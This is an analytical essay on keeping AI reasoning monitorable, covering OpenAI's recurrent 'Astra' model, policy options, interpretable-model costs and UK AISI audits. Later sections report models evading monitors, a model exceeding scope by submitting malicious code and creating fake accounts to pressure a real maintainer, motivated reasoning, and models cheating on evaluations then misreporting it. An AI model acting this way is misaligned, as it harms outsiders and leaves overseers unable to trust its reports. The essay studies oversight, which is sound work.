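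If those numbers are unreadable, the longest hidden computation runs through all 48 revisions and the depth is 608,016, 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, each revision counts separately and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. A regulator that capped depth at 50,000 would ban the model in the first case and allow it in the second.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested which reading was right. They cut the numbers down to carry only tokens that the model gave a probability above 3 per cent. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Even at the first revision, more than 85 per cent of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text, so they were mostly early guesses at the answer. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's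 output.

So a ban on all latent states would have excluded a model that turned out to be about as easy to monitor as a permitted one. But readable snapshots don't always show how a model reached its answer. When DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told to give the answer first, it wrote 9, worked through its reasoning and then changed the 9 to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence while replacing certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it, so the final text omitted a step that the answer depended on.

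Engels and colleagues also caution that their result depends on how Google trained this model, and that heavy training on outcomes could make the same design opaque. DiffusionGemma writes long answers one block after another, and each finished block is ordinary text, which may be part of the reason it did well. A regulator would therefore have to test each new model rather than approve an architecture once. One advantage of the definition is that the rule can loosen without being amended. If researchers learn to read some kind of internal state, that state becomes a readable point and the measured depth falls.

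### The Astra episode

The question became practical on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

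Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of his colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm.

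A factor of two is not much for ordinary transformers. The largest Gemma 3 model is 2.6 times as deep as the smallest, and nobody calls that extra depth a threat to oversight. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders could not check the comparison or quantify it. In any case, many of the critics were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Kahn reports that they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow the models' reasoning.

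OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) gave the critics more evidence. It has a long chapter on monitorability, including tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. As The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. At most lengths of output, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

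OpenAI's *Safety Overview* adds that Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where it was told to try. OpenAI found no sign of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring and matches what the argument from necessity predicts. But as models improve, they can do more tasks with little written reasoning.

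OpenAI also presented Astra as its best-behaved model. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. A commentary on the system card, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, finds it frightening that Astra misbehaves less often in tests and is also better at hiding its actions. Such a model is harder to tell apart from one that has only learned to hide its misbehaviour.

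The two sides also disagree about why monitorability fell. According to the same commentary, OpenAI attributes the loss mostly or entirely to things other than recurrent depth, but the commentary's author doubts this. If OpenAI is right, a rule against recurrence would have left Astra almost as hard to monitor. OpenAI's November study supports the view that architecture is one of several causes, along with better base models, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote.

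Pachocki was in an awkward position because he and Greenblatt had both co-written Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them before adopting a new architecture. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Another commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, quotes him as admitting that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" and points out that OpenAI was still relying mainly on that method.

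In Europe, the paper's request has some official force. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the request into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. In the filing, a developer reports how far a model's reasoning can be monitored. The duty is only to report, so a developer can meet it with a model that is hard to monitor.

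The Astra line has continued, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A week earlier, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports from its pre-release testing that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that greater capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny.

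### From advice to prohibition

The AI industry already had a norm against this when OpenAI built Astra. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) advised developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, at least until other methods of interpreting models give similar insight. The Forum is an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. Its advice applies only "all else equal", a condition that is never met when a new technique makes a model cheaper to run. OpenAI followed the norm of publishing evaluations more closely, since it did report the decline. But the public learned about the architecture from a leak, after OpenAI had chosen it.

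*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, compares the benefit to society of readable reasoning with the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable. How strong a rule has to be depends on the size of this tax. If the benefit is 10 and the tax is 1, the embarrassment of a bad score in a system card may be enough to make a developer keep reasoning readable. If the tax is 6, it probably isn't, and a government would have to legislate. If developers that abandon readable reasoning gain enough to shift business between countries, governments would need an agreement. If the tax is 15, no rule is worth having. Some steps can begin before anyone knows the size of the tax, because Delaney and colleagues think they are useful in any case: published evaluations, government capacity to verify compliance, and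 research into monitoring the architectures that might come next.

Disclosure is the mildest of the official options. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the Astra report, would have companies regularly disclose their models' opaque serial depth, preferably as a multiple of the depth of a model with public weights. Such disclosure would have made Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 usable by outsiders. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built a product on it. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture, since staff interviews and a whistleblower channel might be enough. Each company would also publish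 a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability.

Depth measures what a design permits, so regulators would also want evidence of how monitorable the finished model is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for four indicators: whether the text reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the text improves detection. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company reported all four, but each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer. That makes it hard for any of the three to argue that the request is impractical.

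Governments could also favor interpretable systems in their own purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that US agencies count opacity as a cost when they compare bids. An agency that added $2 million to the price of any system with long latent reasoning would choose a readable system at $10 million over an opaque one at $9 million. Agencies would need a ranking of systems by interpretability, which according to the memo does not exist yet, though opaque serial depth could supply part of one. Private customers could still buy any system, so the rule would do little to drive business abroad, but it would influence only developers who want government contracts.

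Some researchers would go further and ban recurrent architectures outright. A ban is simpler to state than a ceiling, but it can forbid a shallower model while allowing a deeper one. A looped version of the smallest Gemma 3 model, with a depth of about 8,900, would be illegal, while the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, with a depth of 11,662, would be legal. A ceiling would apply the same depth limit to both. The case for a ban is that it is easier to defend, because once the rule allows two loops, a company can always ask for three. Several of the people alarmed by Astra wanted a line that nobody crosses, even slightly.

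### If rivals do not follow

Delaney and colleagues think latent reasoning might offer comparable performance at lower cost, in which case competition could push developers to adopt it even if they would all prefer readable systems. A national rule that applies to every developer solves this within the country but does not bind developers elsewhere.

The damage from that depends on how many customers leave. In an invented example, AI systems commit 100 serious misdeeds, 70 by systems from developers the rule binds and 30 by systems from developers abroad. Monitors miss a tenth of misdeeds when reasoning is readable and half when it is not. They miss seven-tenths for opaque foreign systems, which the regulator can't require anyone to monitor well. If there is no rule and every developer uses latent reasoning, 56 misdeeds go unnoticed. The rule cuts that to 28 if no customers leave, and it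 still helps unless about two-thirds of domestic use moves abroad. The example shows why leakage threatens this rule less than a full-transparency mandate. Customers of a readable frontier model give up some speed or money, but under the mandate they would lose the product, and many more of them would go elsewhere.

The case for a national rule looks weaker if the main fear is a single catastrophe, because one unmonitored system abroad could cause it. The rule would then only lower the chance of a disaster starting at home, and the case for it would depend on whether the government can persuade others to adopt something similar. Constantin notes that Pachocki has himself warned against a race toward systems that cannot be monitored. But a government can verify another country's compliance only if it can learn how that country's private models work, and it would struggle to interview employees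 or protect whistleblowers in a rival state.

The limit is easier to check but harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anyone can compute a model's depth from its published architecture, so a developer could hardly conceal a breach. But a user can retrain a compliant model to loop or to reason in hidden numbers, and no regulator would know. This retraining may be difficult. Engels and colleagues point out that reasoning in ordinary language is deeply established by the time a model has learned from human text, and that switching the model to purely latent reasoning would probably take much more training. Most people who download a model couldn't do that much training, but a well-funded company or a government could.

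## What interpretable designs cost at the frontier

Nobody has built a fully transparent language model that performs nearly as well as the best ones. The most readable models are tiny, and the larger ones that developers describe as interpretable are only partly readable. It is less clear how far behind a readable model built on a frontier budget would be, or how much capability would be lost under the milder rule, which only requires models to reason in text.

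### Training a network to be readable

A transformer is hard to interpret because each of its neurons, the small units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result, connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has only a handful of connections, the network can't spread an idea across hundreds of neurons, so training tends to put each idea in one place.

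To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that gave the right answer a probability of roughly 86 per cent while everything else was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted Python equally well.

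The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier text) finds the mark and copies its kind.

In a harder task, the model had to tell whether a list was inside another list and so needed two closing brackets. Its circuit estimated the depth of nesting by averaging over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A full-transparency mandate is meant to give inspectors this kind of understanding, so that they can predict a failure before anyone has seen one.

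Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be so large that people may need automated help to understand them. They also accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

### What sparsity costs

Removing more weights from a network of fixed total size makes it more readable but less capable. At least among small models, widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, because the connections can be selected from a larger set during training. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Gemma 3 27B has hundreds of times as many.

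The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could reduce this, since the current method leaves many neurons inactive and much of the software still processes the zeros like any other number. But some of the extra computing is due to the hardware, because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form blocks. On the H100, a widely used chip, the circuits that multiply blocks are about 16 times as fast as everything else on the chip combined. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to carry each weight separately, which would leave less room for computation. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of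 GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

Work published since then is on a similar scale. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Its neurons track grammar, the state of characters and basic storytelling conventions, but the model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, reports that the size barrier for weight-sparse models remains. It also discusses Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection is a curve that a person can plot. These networks take more resources to train than standard ones, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

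Developers can make only part of a network sparse to limit the loss of capability. Jacob Drori trained a model with a sparse core, which does the reasoning, and a dense output layer, which turns the result into words. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), this sacrifices less capability than making the whole network sparse. But a strict mandate would have to exempt the output layer to allow this design.

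### How much of a sparse model people can read

The 16-fold figure depends on the circuits being the ones the model actually uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on three tasks in English. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then gave the search procedure a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Ordinary stories wouldn't teach a model the nonsense rule, so the search had probably assembled the behaviour from parts that normally do other jobs. In another test, the full model chose the right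 pronoun 81 per cent of the time in sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the circuits extracted from it got nearly all of these sentences wrong. An inspector who relied on one of those circuits would have been badly misled about the model. Drori blames the search procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examine individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least three-quarters of the lost accuracy, and restoring it only everywhere else recovers no more than a quarter.

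| Model | Share of weights forced to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | about 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | none | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best of these models about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Among the weights that affect predictions most, about a quarter pass the test for one. The test probably misses some readable weights, because its rules can refer only to particular words and their neighbours. But a rule that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. If "understand completely" means accounting for every weight, these small models would fail a full-transparency mandate too.

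### Models with a readable last step

A cheaper approach leaves most of the network alone and makes only its last step readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. In an ordinary transformer, the final internal state goes straight to an output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling first rewrites that state as a sum:

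state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The output layer is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. If a token scores 10, an inspector might find that 4 points came from a concept labelled "medical advice", 3 from other named concepts, 2 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. The names come from an automatic labeller, which tagged about 11 billion passages of training text. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction. Together, the named and unnamed concepts account for about 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions.

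The inspector still can't see why the network activated the "medical advice" concept, because everything before the concept layer is an ordinary transformer. Steerling costs far less than a sparse model partly because much less of it is readable.

| Model | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
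| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling's average is about six points below the mean of the other six models. That gap is a poor measure of how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models differ in many other ways. The other developers used between two and 16 times as much computing as Guide Labs did, which favours their models, but Guide Labs could use newer data and methods than the developers of the oldest models in the table. LLaDA is the closest match in design, since it also fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and it scores ten points higher than Steerling. All of these models are far from the frontier. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, Steerling solved 8.5 per cent of the problems before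 its final round of training, which its developers attribute partly to a shortage of code in the training data.

Guide Labs also trained families of smaller models on the same data with and without the concept layer, which allows a fairer comparison. Its researchers conclude that the layer imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The layer's shrinking share of all parameters supports this. It falls from about 89 per cent in a network of ten million parameters to 4 per cent in Steerling and less than 1 per cent at frontier scale.

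As computing increased, prediction error fell faster in models with the concept layer than in those without it. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that very large models would predict text better with the layer, which is hard to believe. The researchers explain that the layer is too big for the smallest models, so those models start unusually badly and improvement with scale looks steeper. Steerling did slightly worse than the curves predicted, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61. The experiments are evidence that the layer's performance penalty doesn't rise quickly with scale, but they are too noisy to show that it stays fixed up to the frontier.

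### The price of keeping reasoning in text

The narrower rule would avoid all of these penalties and give up only the benefit of latent reasoning. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests rose, in some cases dramatically, as they let it loop more times, up to the point where it used as much computing as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model.

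That comparison is of computing and does not mean the small model was as capable as one with 50 billion parameters. The clearest saving is in memory, because the looped model stores about a fourteenth as many parameters. A developer that could not use loops would have to store a larger model or let the model generate more text.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. It used 13 evaluations to test how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a programming task, from what the model wrote. It also compared models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to 100. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and at that level the small model was easier to monitor.

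Suppose the large model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units in total. The small one uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 units. The monitorability tax is then the extra 6,000 units, which is 60 per cent of what the large model used. The tax can also be measured as the difference in ability when both models use the same compute. With 16,000 units, the large model could reason for 1,600 tokens and give somewhat better answers than the small one. OpenAI describes this difference as small.

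The estimate is rough because the researchers trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier. They measured ability only in mathematics, science and programming, and did not count any extra waiting time for users. The tax may also rise, since OpenAI's later study found that models built on better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

OpenAI also tried a method that takes less compute. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying to that question. This generally made monitoring more effective, especially when the original reasoning was short. A developer would need the extra compute only when someone wanted a closer look.

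### From compute to delay

A compute penalty is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose a readable design needs k times as much training compute as an ordinary one for the same ability, and the compute that frontier developers use grows by a factor of g each year. A developer who always spends as much as the frontier will then reach any given level of ability

log k / log g

years late. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 10-fold penalty means a delay of 1.7 years and a 100-fold penalty 3.3 years. The fourfold rate is an assumption, and the delay gets longer if growth slows.

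| Compute penalty | Twofold growth a year | Threefold | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 years | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 6.6 years | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 years | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

If training compute grows fourfold a year, the compute penalty that Gao and colleagues report for sparse models equals a lag of 3.3 to five years. A model 3.3 years behind the frontier in December 2026 would be about as capable as the best models of August 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out.

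This may overstate the delay, because developers also find better training methods. If those methods tripled the productivity of each unit of computing every year, and worked equally well for readable designs, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year and a 100-fold penalty would cause a delay of only 1.9 years. If they worked only for dense networks, the penalty would triple every year.

A fixed compute penalty keeps readable models a constant number of years behind ordinary ones, but the gap widens if the penalty grows. Suppose the penalty is 100-fold now and doubles whenever frontier compute grows tenfold. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, each doubling adds half a year to the delay. Readable models would reach today's frontier in 3.3 years, but they would reach the frontier of five years from now 4.8 years after ordinary models did.

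The only evidence for a fixed penalty comes from Steerling, where only the last step is readable. For models that are sparse throughout, Gao and colleagues report a single range for the penalty, measured on small models, and no trend. They had difficulty keeping larger models readable, which suggests that the penalty grows with model size or that the method stops working at some size. If the method stops working, waiting longer would not help. The 3.3-year figure is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast.

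The best case would change the expected-value test for a strict mandate. In the earlier example, the mandate gave up a value of 1,000, so it had to lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Suppose instead that this value arrives evenly over 30 years and the mandate only delays it by 3.3 years. The loss would then be about 110, and a reduction of 1.1 points would be enough. But this leaves out the cost of running the models, which is also 100 to 1,000 times higher for sparse designs. An answer that costs one cent from a dense model would cost one to ten dollars, so many uses would not be worth paying for even after the readable model arrived.

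A limit on latent reasoning would probably cause a much shorter delay. If developers needed twice as much compute to reach the same ability without loops, the limit would delay them by six months. Nobody has published the true figure for a frontier model, but the delay would reach 3.3 years only if loops made training compute 100 times as productive. The public would lose little from a six-month delay if every developer faced it.

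## How much targeted audits of complex models can recover

Whether a readable design is worth its drawbacks also depends on how much of the harm from misalignment an audit of a complex system would remove. Researchers have measured this in consumer lending. Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier systems, where the evidence comes from staged tests and a few incidents.

### An audited lender

Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender in their study uses 518 variables to predict whether each person will repay over the next two years, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85 per cent. Its complex model combines many decision trees, and its simple model is a weighted sum of five variables. The researchers trained both models on four-fifths of the files and tested them on the rest.

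In the first test, the regulator dislikes a gap in average scores between the majority and ethnic or racial minorities, who make up about a fifth of the sample. Each audit fixes five weights. The general audit covers the variables that best predict repayment, such as the share of a person's accounts that were ever overdue. The targeted audit covers the variables that best predict minority status, such as the average limit on a person's cards.

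| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Prediction error | Regulator's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.6 | 10.1 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| Simple, lender sets the weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Simple, regulator sets the weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 | 0.125 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.117 |
| Complex, targeted audit | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
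| Complex, regulator's ideal | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.111 |

The targeted audit almost eliminates the approval gap and raises the prediction error by about a tenth. When the regulator sets the simple model's weights, the approval gap falls from 4.6 points to 1.0 in Blattner and colleagues' results table, almost the same as under the general audit. This is a larger reduction than the one percentage point they report in their introduction. This regulator penalises the gap in scores rather than the approval gap, and on that measure its simple model does slightly better than the audited complex one.

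The last column gives the regulator's loss, which is the prediction error plus λ times the gap in scores. In the model, moving from the lender's ideal score to the regulator's adds λ/2 to the error for each unit of gap it removes. The other figures show the error rising by 0.0143 and the gap falling by 0.0921, which implies that λ is about 0.31.

By this measure, the regulator's simple model is no better than leaving the lender unregulated. The targeted audit recovers about two-thirds of the difference between the unregulated lender and the regulator's ideal, and the general audit recovers 57 per cent. Targeting the audit therefore helps, but by less than one would expect from the approval gaps.

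The audit's advantage is partly due to the weakness of the simple model it was compared with. A weighted sum of all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, close to the 0.093 of the trees, so about 85 per cent of the lender's extra error under the simple model came from keeping only five variables. Few people could make sense of 518 weights, but a simple model could use more than five variables without using all 518. A commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.103, the same as the audited complex models and lower than either simple one. The automatic search for variables also chose two nearly redundant ones among its five for the general audit, both of which record whether a debt has gone to a collection agency.

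Blattner and colleagues report that their results hold with more variables, in versions with ten and twenty. But they didn't test the readable models Rudin recommends, such as additive models, and a good one might have closed much of the gap.

### Do both sides gain?

In the second test, the regulator cares only about errors in a downturn, while the lender gives those errors a weight of 20 per cent and errors in good times a weight of 80 per cent. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 files of people whom card issuers had recently turned down, and assumed that all of these people would repay in good times and default in a downturn.

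| Model | Error in good times | Error in a downturn (regulator's loss) | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Simple, lender sets the weights | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
| Simple, regulator sets the weights | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.130 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |
| Complex, regulator's ideal | 0.1305 | 0.1513 | 0.135 |

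The targeted audit recovers 84 per cent of what the regulator loses when the lender is unregulated, and the general audit recovers 81 per cent, so the choice of variables hardly matters here. Loan decisions hardly change either. Among people who would default in a downturn, the approval rate is 64.8 per cent with an unregulated lender, 63.5 per cent under a targeted audit, and 62.1 per cent under the regulator's ideal model. More accurate scores could still improve interest rates and credit limits.

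In Blattner and colleagues' figures, the regulator does better with an audited complex model than with any simple one, but the lender does better only if the regulator would otherwise dictate the simple model. The lender's loss is 0.131 under the targeted audit, 0.142 with a simple model dictated by the regulator, and 0.123 with a simple model it chooses itself. A lender that expected to keep control of the weights would therefore prefer a simplicity rule to the audit, contrary to the paper's claim that both sides prefer the audited complex model to any simple one.

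A rule that limits complexity without also dictating the weights would leave the regulator worse off than no rule. In a downturn, the lender's own simple model has an error of 0.196, compared with 0.178 under no rule, and it also does worse in the fairness test. Even when the regulator dictates the weights, the simple model does only as well as no rule in the downturn test and only slightly better in the fairness test.

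These results are good evidence for auditing credit scores, but the researchers calculated the lender's response from Proposition 1, in which the lender never shifts a distortion to something the audit doesn't cover. A real lender might try to do so. The regulator also knew exactly what the audit should target, because the researchers wrote the disagreement themselves. Someone auditing a frontier model often lacks that knowledge.

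### Auditing without a known disagreement

Existing techniques for auditing frontier AI largely work well on today's systems, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The full study, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profits. It concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

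The study identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Developers don't routinely measure many of the properties involved, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

Taylor's personal view is that current oversight is "pretty decent". He says that when researchers train a model to have a secret goal as a test, other researchers can usually find the goal if the model is aware of it. They have much more trouble when the model is unaware of it, for example when a behaviour appears only after a rare trigger. The system that misbehaves only when ten particular facts are all true would be one such case.

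An auditor could in principle get around the problem by examining the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. Developers have started using simple detectors of this sort in some products. Taylor and colleagues think more advanced methods are promising but not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. Better versions could do for a language model what the targeted audit does for a credit score, provided the auditor knows which internal pattern to look for.

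In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This is reassuring about sabotage in that setting but weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct. The models also included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the frontier.

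### What one incident revealed

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

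The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, which might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, checked whether it was by replaying the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's notes to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

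After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked directly, writing that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every replay. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

An auditor who only interviewed this model would have heard the right answers. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended somewhat on the wording, and only three models clearly showed it when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

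The investigators also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about the maintainer. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

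Motivated reasoning is a problem for any audit that relies on a model's written reasoning, because a reader may accept the model's excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, which found that the company's monitor for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged the behaviour.

Self-reports were also unreliable in ordinary capability tests. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating sometimes tried to cheat, by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. When testers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not mentioned it in their chain of thought either. UK AISI used another language model to review each run for cheating, and people also check transcripts before it publishes results. It found no clear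 tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

### An audit aimed at a known fault

After the incident, the investigators knew what to look for. They wrote 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why a model had stopped short.

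| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
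| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would have been out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, and a more capable model with the same inclination might go ahead. An audit that counted only actions would have missed this difference. The investigators could see it because both models write out their reasoning, which is flawed evidence but made the audit much more informative. They call the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident at all.

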